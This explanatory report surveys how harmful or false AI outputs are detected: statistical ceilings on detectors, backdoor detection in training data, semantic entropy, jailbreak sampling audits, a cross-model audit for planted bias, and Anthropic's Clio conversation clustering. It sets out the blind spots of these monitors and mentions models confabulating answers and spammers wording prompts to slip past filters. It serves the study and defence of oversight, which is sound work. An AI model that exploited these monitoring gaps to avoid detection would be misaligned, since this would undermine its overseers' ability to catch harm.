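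TV is also a ceiling on recall minus false positive rate. A detector that reads only the embedding flags the replies whose embeddings lie in some region E. Write H(E) for the share of harmful replies in that region and B(E) for the share of benign ones. Then

recall − false positive rate = H(E) − B(E) ≤ TV

because TV is the largest value that this difference can take. A detector that makes some decisions at random does no better, since its result is an average over several regions and an average cannot exceed the largest value. A detector reaches the ceiling if it flags exactly those places where the density of harmful replies exceeds that of benign ones.

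Pichler, Romanelli and colleagues (2024), in *On the (In)feasibility of ML Backdoor Detection as an Hypothesis Testing Problem*, express the same limit in terms of errors. If the two things to be told apart are equally common, a detector gets at least (1 − TV)/2 of its decisions wrong. The limit on AUROC comes from research on recognising AI-written text. Recall can never exceed the false positive rate plus TV, and averaging that ceiling over all false positive rates gives the formula that *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) credits to Sadasivan and colleagues:

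AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

Suppose the embedding is a single number, normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 for both harmful and benign replies, and that the harmful average is 0.5 higher. TV is then about 0.20. The best detector flags replies above a threshold. With the threshold halfway between the averages, it catches 60% of harmful replies and flags 40% of benign ones, and this difference of 20 percentage points equals TV, the maximum for any detector. Its AUROC is 0.64, a little below the formula's upper bound of 0.68. Raising the threshold until only 1% of benign replies are flagged lowers recall to 3.4%. If 100 out of 100,000 replies are harmful, a reviewer would then read about 1,000 benign replies to find three or four harmful ones.

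The table gives the best possible results for larger differences between the averages.

| Difference between averages | TV | Best AUROC | Best recall at a 1% false positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.64 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 0.38 | 0.76 | 9.2% |
| 2 | 0.68 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.87 | 0.98 | 75% |

These limits also apply to supervised detectors. A classifier can learn from labels where harmful replies are relatively dense, but labels do not change how many harmful and benign replies lie there. With a difference of 0.5, even a classifier trained on unlimited labels would miss more than 96% of harmful replies at the best threshold for a 1% false positive rate.

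Processing the embedding further cannot raise TV either, and it often discards information. If nearly all replies in the example were benign, k-means with k = 2 would split them near the benign average. With only the cluster labels, the best detector at a 1% false positive rate would flag a random 2% of the upper cluster and catch 1.4% of harmful replies instead of 3.4%.

Only a representation with more information can raise the limit on detection, for example one that keeps more of the text or includes the surrounding conversation. Judging several outputs together can also help. Suppose an account's replies are either all harmful or all benign, and vary independently. The average of 25 replies has a fifth of the standard deviation of a single reply, so a difference of 0.5 standard deviations between harmful and benign replies becomes 2.5. Recall at a 1% false positive rate then rises from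 3.4% to 57%. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* similarly argues that the total variation distance between human and machine text approaches 1 exponentially fast as the number of samples grows. The gain shrinks if an account mixes a few harmful replies with many benign ones, or if its replies are near-copies of one another.

Nobody can calculate TV for a real embedding without labelled examples, and even a labelled test can only estimate a lower bound. If a classifier reaches a recall of 50% at a false positive rate of 20% on a large test set, TV is probably at least about 0.3, but a better classifier might show a higher value. Cao and colleagues' best AUROC for hate speech, 0.64, happens to match the worked example, but this does not prove that the information was missing. Outlier scores can fall far below the ceiling, as in the earlier example with 768 coordinates, where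 TV was 0.87.

### Detecting planted training examples

Research on backdoors allows a controlled test of detection by clustering, because the researchers plant the unwanted examples themselves. An attacker creates a backdoor by altering some of a model's training data so that the model makes a chosen mistake whenever a certain mark, the trigger, appears. In *Detecting Backdoor Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Activation Clustering*, Chen, Carvalho and colleagues (2018) used pictures of stop signs with a sticky note on them, labelled as speed-limit signs. The defender has the training set but does not know the trigger or which examples are planted.

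Chen and colleagues' method, activation clustering, starts by training a classifier on the suspect data. For each example, it records the vector that the classifier computes just before its prediction. It then takes each class separately, reduces the vectors to ten coordinates and uses k-means to split them into two clusters. They expected the vectors for planted and genuine speed limits to differ because the classifier gives both the same prediction for different reasons. On handwritten digits with 10% of each class planted, the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, was nearly 100%. Clustering the raw images instead gave 15.8%.

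K-means splits every class in two, whether or not anyone has tampered with it, so the defender needs a rule for naming the bad cluster. Chen and colleagues tried three:

- Relative size assumes that planted examples are a minority of known maximum size. Clean classes often split fairly evenly, but some split 70/30, much as a class with 30% planted examples would.
- The silhouette score measures how well separated the two clusters are, on the assumption that planted examples form a distinct group. It was usually higher for poisoned classes, but the class of warning signs scored 0.09 both with and without planted images.
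- Exclusionary reclassification removes a cluster, retrains the classifier and checks whether it gives the removed examples their original labels. It worked in every test, at the cost of retraining.

The last rule works because every training example has a class label. A reader can also supply the missing judgement. In a collection of film reviews, clustering produced groups of 4,798 and 479 reviews, and the main word in the smaller group was the planted signature. Chen and colleagues point out that the smaller group's other common words included "good" and "fun", which is odd for reviews labelled negative.

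Tran, Li and Mądry (2018), in *Spectral Signatures in Backdoor Attacks*, look for planted examples along a single direction. They also begin with the vectors that a trained classifier computes for the examples in one class. They subtract the average vector and find the direction in which the vectors vary most. Each example's outlier score is its squared position along that direction. The defender removes the examples with the highest scores and retrains the classifier.

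They proved that this works if the planted and genuine averages are far enough apart. Let ε be the planted share and σ² a limit on the variance within each group in any direction. A sufficient condition is

(distance between the averages)² ≥ 6σ²/ε

The averages must be about 11σ apart if 5% of the examples are planted, and about 24σ apart if 1% are. The required distance grows as the share shrinks because a small group adds little to the overall variance, roughly its share ε times the squared distance. In the earlier example of ten harmful replies among 500, two units from the benign centre, the harmful group adds only about 0.08 to a benign variance of 1, so the direction of greatest variation could easily have nothing to do with harm. Tran and colleagues did not try to find the smallest possible constant, so the method may work at shorter distances.

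On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, planting 250 images among the 5,000 of one class was enough to install a backdoor in a classifier. Spectral signatures removed many, and often all, of the planted images, but failed when applied to the raw pictures. Tran and colleagues' explanation is that training strengthens the trigger's signal because the trigger helps the classifier predict the planted labels. An off-the-shelf embedding model has had no comparable training to enlarge the difference between harmful and benign chatbot replies.

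Both methods therefore depend on separation between planted and benign examples in the classifier's vectors, which is not always present. According to *An Overview of Backdoor Attacks Against Deep Neural Networks and Possible Defences* (2021), subtle patterns leave the two poorly separated. *Backdoor Vulnerabilities in Normally Trained Deep Learning Models* (2022) tested activation clustering on triggers that arise without tampering and found that silhouette scores did not distinguish sets containing them from clean ones. Work on both methods continues, and *Optimizing Spectral Signature in Code Backdoor Detection* (2025) adapts spectral signatures to models of computer code.

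### Planted or natural?

Khaddaj, Leclerc and colleagues argue in *Rethinking Backdoor Attacks* (2023) that, without assumptions about the data or the attack, no method can distinguish planted triggers from features that occur naturally. They support this with examples, not a theorem. In one, they added hats to training pictures of cats without changing the labels, and models trained on the pictures became more likely to classify images containing hats as cats. Cat owners could have put hats on their cats and uploaded the same pictures, so the data can show that hats go with cats but not whether an attacker added them. In another example, adding a tennis ball to a picture could make a model classify it as "tennis ball", although nobody had altered the training data.

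Every defence therefore makes assumptions, and Khaddaj and colleagues list those behind existing defences. Activation clustering and spectral signatures assume that planted examples are separable in the model's internal vectors. An attacker who knows this assumption can design an attack that violates it.

Their own assumption is that the planted feature is the strongest in the data. They define strength by its effect on training. Let g(k) be the average score that models give to the correct class on examples with a feature, when k training examples have that feature. Its strength is then

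s(k) = g(k + 1) − g(k)

or the effect of adding one more such example. A successful backdoor must have a large effect somewhere, because models do poorly on the planted examples without it and well with it. If some natural feature were stronger, they argue, it would make a better trigger, and a defence would have no reason to single out the planted one.

To estimate strengths, Khaddaj and colleagues trained 100,000 image classifiers for each test on random parts of CIFAR-10. They fitted a linear formula that predicts a classifier's score on one image based on which other images were in its training set. They proved that the planted examples are the strongest group of their size if the formula is accurate enough and the planted feature is sufficiently stronger than all others. Checking every group is impractical, so they used repeated approximate searches.

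They first tested the assumption using their knowledge of which images were planted. In seven of eight settings, the estimated strengths ranked planted images above others with an AUROC of at least 0.97. The AUROC was 0.61 in the eighth, where the training set contained so many planted images that one more made almost no difference. Training on 30% of the data at a time, instead of half, raised it to 0.99. The searches, which were run without information about which images were planted, reached AUROCs between 0.74 and 0.96.

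Next they removed the highest-scoring images, usually a tenth of the data, and retrained. In a setting with 1.5% planted images, accuracy on images with the trigger rose from 20% to 85%. Activation clustering left it at 20%, and spectral signatures raised it to 31%. A method by Jin and colleagues, which assumes that planted examples do not improve accuracy on clean ones, did slightly better than the strongest-feature method in six of the eight settings and worse in the other two. More than one assumption can therefore work, but the tests do not show which will hold against an unknown attack.

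Finding the strongest feature does not show that an attack took place, because clean data have a strongest feature too. A defender who always removes a tenth of the images would discard harmless ones when the data are clean. Pichler and colleagues criticise almost all earlier defences for being tested only on backdoored models, with no false positive rate for clean ones.

Pichler and colleagues also prove the kind of theorem that Khaddaj and colleagues did not. They ask whether a detector can determine if a training set contains any planted examples when it is given the exact clean distribution but not the planted one. They require that the two distributions overlap only slightly, if at all. If there are infinitely many possible data points, every detector does no better than guessing on some pair of distributions. With finitely many, success against every possible attack requires a minimum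 amount of training data, which grows with the number of possible data points. For grey images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 shades, an overlap of 0.1 and an error rate of 10%, their formula gives a minimum with more than 900 digits. The distributions differ greatly in these cases, so the difficulty comes from not having a description of what to look for. The theorem does not rule out detectors that work against particular attacks, and Pichler and colleagues say that several do.

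All of this research concerns training data, so it applies to AI outputs only by analogy. Whether an example was planted depends on who put it there, much as whether a reply is harmful depends on a company's policy, and the data may not reveal either. The remedies carry over less well than the problem does. Activation clustering and spectral signatures use class labels to sort training examples before looking for anything unusual, but logged replies usually have no such labels. The strongest-feature method measures how an example affects a model trained on it. A chatbot's reply may never be used for training, and if it were, its effect on the next model would be a poor measure of the harm it did to the person who read it.

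## Clustering repeated answers from one model

Researchers use semantic entropy, the spread in meaning among a model's repeated answers to one prompt, mainly to detect false answers. A model generates words partly at random, so in theory its answers will keep changing if it has not learned the correct one. The method misses a wrong answer that the model repeats every time, and it does not measure whether an answer is harmful.

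### How to calculate semantic entropy

Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, set out the standard method, which three of them had first proposed in 2023. They ask a model the same question several times, usually ten, and group the answers. Two answers go into the same group only if each entails the other, meaning that if either is true, the other must be too. A second language model checks this. "Paris" and "It's Paris" go into the same group as answers to a question about the capital of France. "1 October 1998" entails "1998", but "1998" does not entail "1 October 1998", so these go into separate groups. In one of the researchers' examples, this split made a correct answer look like a probable error.

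The next step is to estimate each group's probability. If the model's own probabilities are available, the researcher scales those of the sampled answers to add up to 1 and sums them within each group. Otherwise, the share of answers in the group serves as an estimate, and Farquhar and colleagues found that it works about as well. Semantic entropy is then

H = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

where pₖ is the probability of group k. Suppose a model answers ten times when asked in which year a bridge opened. Five answers say 1931, three say 1932 and two say 1913. With natural logarithms,

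H = −(0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.3 ln 0.3 + 0.2 ln 0.2) ≈ 0.35 + 0.36 + 0.32 = 1.03

in units called nats. If all ten answers say 1931, there is one group with probability 1, and H is 0. Ten different years would give the maximum, ln 10, or about 2.30.

This calculation doesn't use the correct year. If the bridge opened in 1913, the ten answers of 1931 are all wrong but have an entropy of 0, while the mixed set has an entropy of 1.03 and contains the right answer twice. Zero entropy therefore shows only that the sampled answers agree. It doesn't show that the model always gives that answer, because a model that gives a different answer 10% of the time will still give ten matching answers in 35% of trials.

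### Detecting arbitrary errors

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to detect what they call confabulations, answers that are both wrong and arbitrary. For example, a model asked which protein the drug sotorasib targets might name the right variant in one sample and a wrong one in the next. They exclude consistent errors, such as those caused by a common misconception in the training data. They also exclude systematic failures of reasoning and cases where a model "lies" in pursuit of a reward. They warn that the method cannot guarantee factual answers because it does not help with systematically bad outputs.

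Within that scope, semantic entropy performed well. It was tested on six models from the LLaMA 2, Falcon and Mistral families, using five sets of questions that covered trivia, general knowledge, biology, Google searches and arithmetic. Averaged over the 30 combinations of model and question set, it detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy calculated from the exact wording, without grouping answers by meaning. A supervised classifier, trained on labelled answers using the model's internal vectors, reached 0.687 and did worse when its training questions came from a different set. Semantic entropy is unsupervised, so it needed no new labels when the subject changed.

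The wrong answers in these tests included errors that the models made consistently, which semantic entropy cannot detect. Because the method still performed well overall, Farquhar and colleagues infer that confabulations made up much of the error in these models. That may not be true of other models or questions.

Longer answers need an extra step because two paragraphs rarely entail each other in full. For biographies written by GPT-4, the researchers split each text into individual claims and had a language model write questions that each claim would answer. GPT-4 then answered every question three more times. The researchers scored each claim by averaging the entropies of the answers to its questions. In a test of 150 claims about 21 people, this method detected false claims better than asking the model whether each claim was likely to be true.

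*Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* describes low-entropy answers as more trustworthy and recommends the method as a safety gate, alongside other safeguards. Low-entropy answers are more often correct on average, but a gate that stops only high-entropy answers would pass any medical error that the model repeats consistently.

### When all the answers agree and are wrong

Such errors are common in some tests. In *Semantic Energy*, Ma, Pan and colleagues (2025) tested Qwen3-8B and ERNIE-21B-A3B on two sets of factual questions, one in Chinese and one in English. They examined the questions for which all of a model's sampled answers had the same meaning. Semantic entropy is 0 for all of these questions, so it cannot rank them, and its AUROC is exactly 0.5 (ties count as half).

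| Model and questions | Share of consistent answers that were wrong | AUROC of semantic entropy | AUROC of semantic energy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, Chinese | 44% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B, English | 25% | 0.50 | 0.62 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, Chinese | 23% | 0.50 | 0.59 |
| ERNIE-21B-A3B, English | 14% | 0.50 | 0.66 |

Ma and colleagues attribute the failure to the use of probabilities. Before choosing each token, a language model computes a score, called a logit, for every possible token. It then converts the logits into probabilities that add up to 1, and these depend only on the differences between logits. With two possible tokens, logits of 10 and 8 give probabilities of 88% and 12%, and so do logits of 2 and 0. According to Ma and colleagues, low logits can indicate that a model has had little training on a subject, and the conversion discards this information.

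Their alternative, semantic energy, groups the answers in the same way but scores each group by its logits. When all the answers fall into one group, the score is

U = −(average logit of the chosen tokens)

with the average taken first within each answer and then over the answers. A higher U means greater uncertainty. Across all questions, including those with several groups, semantic energy raised the AUROC by 3 to 6 percentage points. Ma and colleagues concede that training does not fix the scale of the logits, so they are only an approximate sign of what a model knows. An outside auditor who sees only a model's text cannot use them at all.

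Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, measured how often answers agree so completely that semantic entropy is useless. The main test used 790 questions from TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions. The model, apparently Qwen3-14B, answered each question ten times, using at most 40 tokens each time. Liu first grouped the answers by how many pairs of adjacent characters they shared, and all ten fell into one group for 40% of the questions. Grouping by embeddings raised this to 79%.

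Widespread agreement limits what semantic entropy can do over the whole set. Suppose a share c of questions produces a single group, whether the model's answer is right or wrong. A wrong answer can outscore a right one only if its own entropy is above zero, and pairs where both have zero entropy count as half. So even if semantic entropy ranked all the other pairs perfectly,

AUROC ≤ 1 − c + c²/2

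which is 0.68 when c is 40% and 0.52 when c is 79%. Liu measured 0.548 with character overlap and 0.542 with embeddings. The second figure is slightly above its ceiling, so wrong answers must have formed a single group somewhat less often than right ones.

Both of Liu's percentages depend on doubtful ways of grouping answers. "The museum opens at nine" and "The museum opens at ten" share 19 of their 25 distinct character pairs, an overlap of 0.76. Liu's threshold for joining two answers was 0.4, so this method would treat them as having the same meaning. Liu also used an entailment model to check a sample of the single groups formed by embeddings, and only 19% of the answer pairs entailed each other. Liu replies that two answers can make the same main point with different details. Liu also reports conflicting effects of changing the thresholds. In the main text, a stricter threshold produces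 more single groups, which is impossible for a fixed set of answers, while in the appendix it produces fewer.

Grouping by entailment, as Farquhar and colleagues do, put all ten answers in one group for only 6% to 9% of the first 200 questions, compared with 28.5% using character overlap. Yet semantic entropy detected errors no better than chance, with AUROCs of 0.50 to 0.51 and wide margins of error, so poor grouping is unlikely to be the whole explanation. TruthfulQA asks about misconceptions that many people repeat, and models trained on human writing may repeat them consistently too.

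The rate of agreement also varied widely between models. On the same 200 questions, using character overlap, it was 5.5% for LLaMA-3.2-3B, but only 1% for Mistral-7B and for the version of Qwen3-14B that had not yet been trained to follow instructions and give preferred answers. Liu attributes the effect mainly to preference training, in which a model learns from pairs of answers to favour the better one. But in the two model families where Liu could isolate this stage, it raised the rate by only 2.5 and 0.5 percentage points. Longer answers agreed less often. On 50 questions, raising the limit from 40 to 200 tokens cut Qwen3-14B's rate from 32% to 8%. Liu recommends that anyone planning to rely on semantic entropy measure the rate on their own model and questions.

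Like Ma and colleagues, Liu recovered some information from within individual answers. Token entropy measures how evenly a model spreads its probability over possible next tokens, averaged over one answer. Its AUROC was 0.60 on questions whose answers all fell into a single character-overlap group. The improvement is modest, and such a detector would still miss most errors at a low false positive rate.

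In *BEACON*, Bera, Ali and colleagues (2026) found that semantic entropy performed poorly on a broader range of questions. They asked Mistral-7B questions from seven sets and measured an AUROC of 0.595 for semantic entropy alone. A classifier trained on labelled answers reached 0.812 by combining 31 measurements, including semantic entropy and whether the answer changed when the model reasoned step by step.

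That comparison probably overstates the classifier's ability to recognise errors. When Bera and colleagues trained and tested it on each question set separately, its AUROC ranged from 0.54 to 0.75, always lower than on the combined sets. The share of wrong answers varied from 27% to 85% between sets, so the combined classifier may have scored well partly by recognising the type of question. Smaller training sets could also explain some of the drop. The labels are uncertain because the researchers counted an answer as wrong if its embedding was not close enough to that of any reference answer, so a correct answer in unusual wording could be marked wrong.

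Even so, one of their question sets clearly shows the problem of consistent errors. Many of its questions cannot be answered from the material provided, and Mistral-7B usually invented answers to these instead of refusing, without any sign of uncertainty. All the uncertainty measures were close to useless there, and the classifier that combined them reached only 0.56.

### From false answers to harmful ones

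Semantic entropy is even more weakly connected with harm than with error. In the earlier example, a publisher's policy forbids revealing the end of an unpublished novel. Suppose its chatbot answers each prompt ten times.

| Prompt | Ten answers | Semantic entropy | Answers that break the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| How does the novel end? | All refuse | 0 | None |
| How does the novel end? | All reveal the same ending | 0 | Ten |
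| How does the novel end? | Five refuse, five reveal it | 0.69 | Five |
| What should I call my cat? | Ten different names | 2.30 | None |

The cat's name has the highest semantic entropy, and leaking the ending every time scores the same as refusing every time. The leaked ending may also be accurate, so even a perfect detector of false answers would not flag it. Semantic entropy does rise in the third case, where the model sometimes refuses and sometimes complies. This can reveal an unreliable safeguard, unless harmless variation in the answers hides it.

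Repeated sampling has another use that does not depend on entropy: it can expose harmful answers that a model gives only occasionally. If each answer is harmful with probability q, the chance of seeing at least one in k answers is

1 − (1 − q)ᵏ

If each answer independently has a 5% chance of being harmful, the chance of getting at least one harmful answer is 14% with three answers and 40% with ten. *An Empirical Study of Multi-Generation Sampling for Jailbreak Detection in Large Language Models* (Luo and Gowda, 2026) tested the effect of taking more answers on four small models, using prompts from JailbreakBench, a public collection of harmful requests. The study took up to five answers per prompt and counted the prompt as a successful jailbreak if any answer was harmful. Success rates rose with the number of answers, and most of the increase came by the third.

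Luo and Gowda conclude that about three answers are enough for a practical audit, but their evidence supports this only for fairly frequent harms. A harmful answer that appears once in 100 attempts has a 3% chance of appearing in three, and a test that stops at five will usually miss it too. Luo and Gowda labelled the answers with simple automatic rules, and labelling mistakes may also account for some of the increase. If such rules wrongly label 2% of harmless answers as harmful, independently each time, they will count 2% of prompts that produce only harmless answers as successful jailbreaks after one answer and almost 10% after five.

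They also tested an unsupervised detector that looks for inconsistent meanings among a model's answers and uses an isolation forest to find unusual cases. It relies on a signal similar to the one semantic entropy uses. It found more of the harmful cases than a word-based classifier did, but it also produced many false positives. False positives were a bigger problem in the models with stronger safety training, because harmful answers were rare and ordinary variation among harmless ones made up most of the signal.

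The word-based classifier, which Luo and Gowda trained on labelled answers, had a different weakness. It associated harm with instructional style, including phrases such as "start by" and "here are", so a refusal that continued "here are some resources" could trigger it. Yet only 3 of the 16 harmful outputs from distilgpt2, the model with the weakest safety training, contained such phrases. Gemma, one of the models with stronger safety training, produced only four harmful outputs. With numbers this small, the study provides little evidence of how often either detector would fail in use.

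### Comparing one model with others

A model's fixed answer can stand out when other models answer the same prompt differently. *Propaganda AI* (Min, Pham and colleagues, 2025) uses this idea in an audit to find subjects on which a model takes an unusually uniform position, whether because someone manipulated its training or through accidental bias. The researchers gave five models 360 prompts on 12 topics, including vaccination, immigration and Tesla, and collected six answers per prompt from each model. A language model then grouped the answers by entailment.

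For each model and prompt, they calculated a suspicion score from 0 to 100:

S = 0.4 × confidence + 0.6 × divergence

Confidence is 100 when semantic entropy is zero and falls as entropy rises. Divergence combines the share of other models whose typical answer differs with the size of the difference. The audit flags a case if entropy is at most 0.3, the model disagrees with at least 60% of the others, and S, the score based on confidence and divergence, is at least 85. With six answers, even a five-to-one split has an entropy of 0.45, so the audit can flag a case only if all six answers agree. Confidence is then 100, and S reaches 85 only if divergence is at least 75. When the aim is to detect confabulations, such agreement counts in an answer's favour.

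Min and colleagues found unusual positions on nine of the 12 topics. Asked about a cautious, middle-ground climate policy, GPT-4o consistently replied that it would undermine the urgency of scientific warnings, while the other models acknowledged trade-offs. Mistral-7B said there were no valid philosophical arguments for uncertainty about vaccines, while others mentioned scepticism and the precautionary principle. Both cases scored 100, but semantic entropy alone would have scored both 0 and classed the answers as reliable.

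In a more controlled test, Min and colleagues trained four models to speak negatively about one public figure, using only 100 biased question-and-answer pairs and 100 unrelated ones. The audit flagged 71% to 100% of the prompts about that person, depending on the model, while scores for unaltered models remained low. This shows that the audit can detect a planted bias when the comparison models do not share it. The test covered only one kind of bias, and the method works only if the auditor chooses the right topic.

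A flag does not show that an answer is wrong or harmful. The groups of answers are unlabeled, whether they come from one model or five, and the model whose answer differs may be the only one that is right. Min and colleagues therefore treat flags as cases for review, and a person or a language-model judge still has to assess the content of the answers.

The comparison also uses the majority as its standard. Suppose three of the five models share a bias and the other two agree on an unbiased answer. Each biased model disagrees with two of its four peers (50%), too few to be flagged, while each unbiased model disagrees with three (75%) and may be flagged. If all five share the bias, they do not disagree and the audit flags none of them. The audit deliberately leaves out patterns common to most models because Min and colleagues interpret them as probable effects of shared training data or of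 views widespread in society.

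## Clustering the traffic of a deployed AI system

A company can also cluster many users' conversations with one model. In December 2024, Anthropic described Clio, its system for doing this, and several cases of misuse that its staff found with it. In those cases, many conversations or accounts followed the same pattern. A single harmful conversation on an ordinary subject is much harder to find this way.

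### From conversations to clusters

Clio starts with a sample of conversations. A language model answers set questions about each one, and Tamkin and colleagues call the answers facets. Facets include the user's overall request, the languages used, and a rating from 1 to 5 of how concerning the conversation is. When a question calls for a description, the model must answer in at most two sentences, assume neither good nor bad faith, and leave out names and other proper nouns.

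Clio clusters short descriptions of conversations, not Claude's replies. An embedding model turns each description into a vector of 768 numbers, and k-means groups the vectors. Clustering descriptions helps when spammers vary their wording, because ten different prompts for the same spam can produce almost the same description. But a description can lose the detail that matters. Without names, a leaflet for a real council candidate and one for a character in a novel could both be described as "write a leaflet for a candidate in a local election", although only the first breaks Anthropic's rule against campaigning. When reviewers compared 200 conversations with their descriptions, they judged 96% of the descriptions accurate. The most common fault was leaving out some of the requests in long conversations on several topics.

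The choice of question affects which conversations are grouped together, since descriptions of a user's prompting style produce different clusters from descriptions of the topic. Similarly, an instruction to the embedding model changed how prompt injections clustered in Damianakis and Psounis's experiment. The analyst sets the number of clusters, k, according to the size of the sample, sometimes to many thousands. Tamkin and colleagues found that k-means worked surprisingly well even though conversations form a continuum. Because there are no clear gaps between conversations, some cluster boundaries are arbitrary.

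To name a cluster, another language model reads 50 random descriptions from inside it and the 50 nearest from outside. It writes a two-sentence summary and a name of at most ten words. Both should fit most of the conversations in the cluster. The model then builds a hierarchy by proposing broader categories for batches of about 40 neighbouring clusters, merging duplicates, assigning each cluster to the best category and renaming the categories. Tamkin and colleagues estimate that processing 100,000 conversations costs $48.81, assuming 1,000 clusters at the lowest level, 100 above them and 10 at the top.

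Analysts browse the result as a tree or a map, which they can colour by facets such as the concern score. In ordinary runs, Clio protects privacy by discarding clusters with too few conversations or accounts. *CLIOPATRA* (2026), a study of how private information can leak from such systems, gives a minimum of 50 conversations as an example. Safety runs skip this step because it would remove small groups of harmful conversations. A few authorised employees can trace results from safety runs to individual accounts and read the conversations in a suspicious cluster.

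### Why repetition exposed the spam

In late September 2024, Anthropic's staff discovered the search-engine spam network described earlier, in which no single conversation broke the policy. According to Platformer's *How Claude uses AI to identify new threats*, a news article based on interviews with Clio's developers, the accounts appeared as an isolated cluster on the map. Their operators had worded the prompts carefully, apparently to get past Anthropic's filters. Miles McCain, one of the developers, told Platformer that generating keywords for your own blog is fine, but doing it abusively across many accounts is not.

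In another case, many accounts used the same complex prompt structure to get Claude to take part in sexually explicit role-play. Each conversation broke the policy, but Anthropic generally doesn't remove an account for a single violation of this kind. It removed these accounts because they were coordinated. In a third case, unusually heavy traffic from several accounts led staff to people reselling access to Claude.

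Repetition changes what k-means does. In the earlier worked example, k-means cut a benign cluster in half, which lowered the total squared distance by about 318, instead of giving ten harmful replies their own centre. Now suppose a campaign produces 200 nearly identical replies, again 2 units from the centre of the 490 benign ones. Giving them a separate centre would lower the total by

(200 × 490 / 690) × 2² ≈ 568

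so k-means would put a centre near them. The new cluster would also take in about 130 benign replies, but 60% of its contents would come from the campaign. A reviewer who read five replies from it at random would have a 99% chance of seeing at least one from the campaign. Each harmful reply is as close to the benign ones as before, and only the number of copies has changed.

The minimum size at which a campaign forms its own cluster depends on k. Anthropic keeps the values of k secret because they would reveal how much coordinated activity could go undetected. The minimum size also depends on how much traffic Clio samples. If the sample were 1% of all conversations, a campaign of 20,000 conversations would contribute about 200, and a campaign of 500 would contribute about five. A single harmful conversation would have a 1% chance of being in the sample.

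### What the 94% accuracy figure measures

Tamkin and colleagues tested Clio on 19,476 artificial conversations. They wrote 20 broad categories, such as financial planning, and had Claude generate narrower topics and then conversations in 15 languages. Clio described and clustered the conversations without access to the categories. Claude then assigned each cluster to the best-matching category of the 20. This put 94% of the conversations in the right category, compared with 5% for random guessing.

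The test measures how well Clio sorts conversations by topic. If 1% of the conversations in every category broke a policy, Clio could place all of them in clusters with benign conversations on the same subjects and still score 100%.

Accuracy fell to 84% in a second test, which used 19,488 conversations in 18 concerning categories, including illegal drug manufacturing and dangerous do-it-yourself medical procedures. Tamkin and colleagues attribute some of the drop to Claude's evasiveness about such subjects and some to overlapping categories, such as conspiracy theories and pseudoscientific health advice. Since every conversation was meant to be concerning, the test measures how well Clio distinguishes kinds of harm. Neither test measures recall or the false positive rate for finding harmful conversations among benign ones.

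### Comparison with safety classifiers

Anthropic also uses trained classifiers to flag harmful conversations. To check these classifiers, Tamkin and colleagues ran Clio on 500,000 randomly sampled conversations from two weeks in October and November 2024 and had Claude 3.5 Sonnet give each conversation a concern score. They then compared each cluster's average score with the share of its conversations that the classifiers had flagged.

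The correlation between the two methods across clusters was 0.71, so a straight-line relationship would account for about half of the variation (0.71² ≈ 0.5). Agreement on individual conversations may well be lower, because many disagreements cancel out when averaged over a cluster. The clusters where the methods disagreed were more useful, because they pointed to possible mistakes by the classifiers.

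| Type of conversation | Classifiers | Concern score |
|---|---|---|
| Writing an uncensored novel with extreme sexual and violent content | Flagged 60% | High |
| Unconstrained role-play with sensitive themes | Flagged 31% | High |
| Translating sexually explicit text | Often missed it | High |
| Résumés and job applications | Often flagged them | Low |
| Programming questions related to security or networks | Flagged several clusters | Low |
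| Combat statistics in Dungeons & Dragons, a fantasy game | Often flagged them | Low |

The 60% and 31% figures would be the classifiers' recall only if every conversation in those clusters broke the policy. If half of the role-plays did, the flagged 31% of the cluster could contain anywhere from none to 62% of the violations.

The false alarms seem to come from surface features. Résumés contain personal details, which also occur in forbidden attempts to track people, and Dungeons & Dragons combat statistics are full of attacks and damage. Platformer reports that Anthropic refined its classifiers after Clio's developers reported the Dungeons & Dragons problem. Clustering helped by grouping scattered mistakes into a few recognisable types, because no single résumé would have shown a pattern.

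This comparison uses the concern score as ground truth, although a language model produced it. Tamkin and colleagues support the score's reliability with a rank correlation of 0.84 between it and human ratings of 200 conversations. They chose half of these conversations at random and half from those that Anthropic's automated tools had already flagged. A model could match the human ratings closely on this sample by distinguishing conspicuous cases from ordinary conversations. The sample probably contained few harmful conversations that the tools had missed, so the correlation is weak evidence of how well the score works on them.

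The prompt for the concern score also covers safety in general, without stating Anthropic's policy. Its example of a conversation scoring 2, described as "likely harmless", is a heated but civil debate about politics. A polite campaign leaflet might score no higher, even though Anthropic forbids it. If the classifiers also missed the leaflet, the two methods would agree, so comparing them would not reveal the mistake.

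### Averages can hide harmful conversations

Suppose a cluster contains 5,000 conversations, of which 4,995 have a concern score of 1 and five have a score of 5. The average is

(4,995 × 1 + 5 × 5) / 5,000 = 1.004

If the model mistakenly gives 2% of the conversations in a harmless cluster a score of 2, the cluster's average is 1.02, so it would rank as more concerning. Tamkin and colleagues left clusters averaging below 1.75 out of their chart comparing concern scores with classifier flags, to make it easier to read. This cluster would need 938 conversations with a score of 5 to reach 1.75.

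The cluster's name probably wouldn't reveal the five harmful conversations either. The chance that the 50 randomly chosen descriptions include any of them is about 5%, and even if they did, the name is supposed to describe what most of the conversations have in common.

Ranking clusters by their highest score would put this one at the top if the model scored the five conversations correctly. But a reviewer could then use the scores to find the harmful conversations directly, without clustering. Scoring mistakes also matter more under this ranking. If the model wrongly gave a 5 to one benign conversation in 1,000, almost every cluster of 5,000 conversations would contain at least one such mistake.

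Narrowing the sample before clustering can raise the share of harmful conversations. Before the 2024 US elections, Anthropic had Claude select conversations related to American politics or voting, then ran Clio on them. Some clusters contained explanations of the political system or academic research. Anthropic reviewed others further and removed some accounts, mostly for ordinary campaigning such as producing campaign material.

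To see why this helps, suppose 100 of a million conversations ask for campaign leaflets, and the selection keeps 10,000 conversations, including all 100. The share of leaflet requests rises from 0.01% to 1%. But as with instructed embeddings, someone has to choose in advance what to look for.

### Stated limits and later systems

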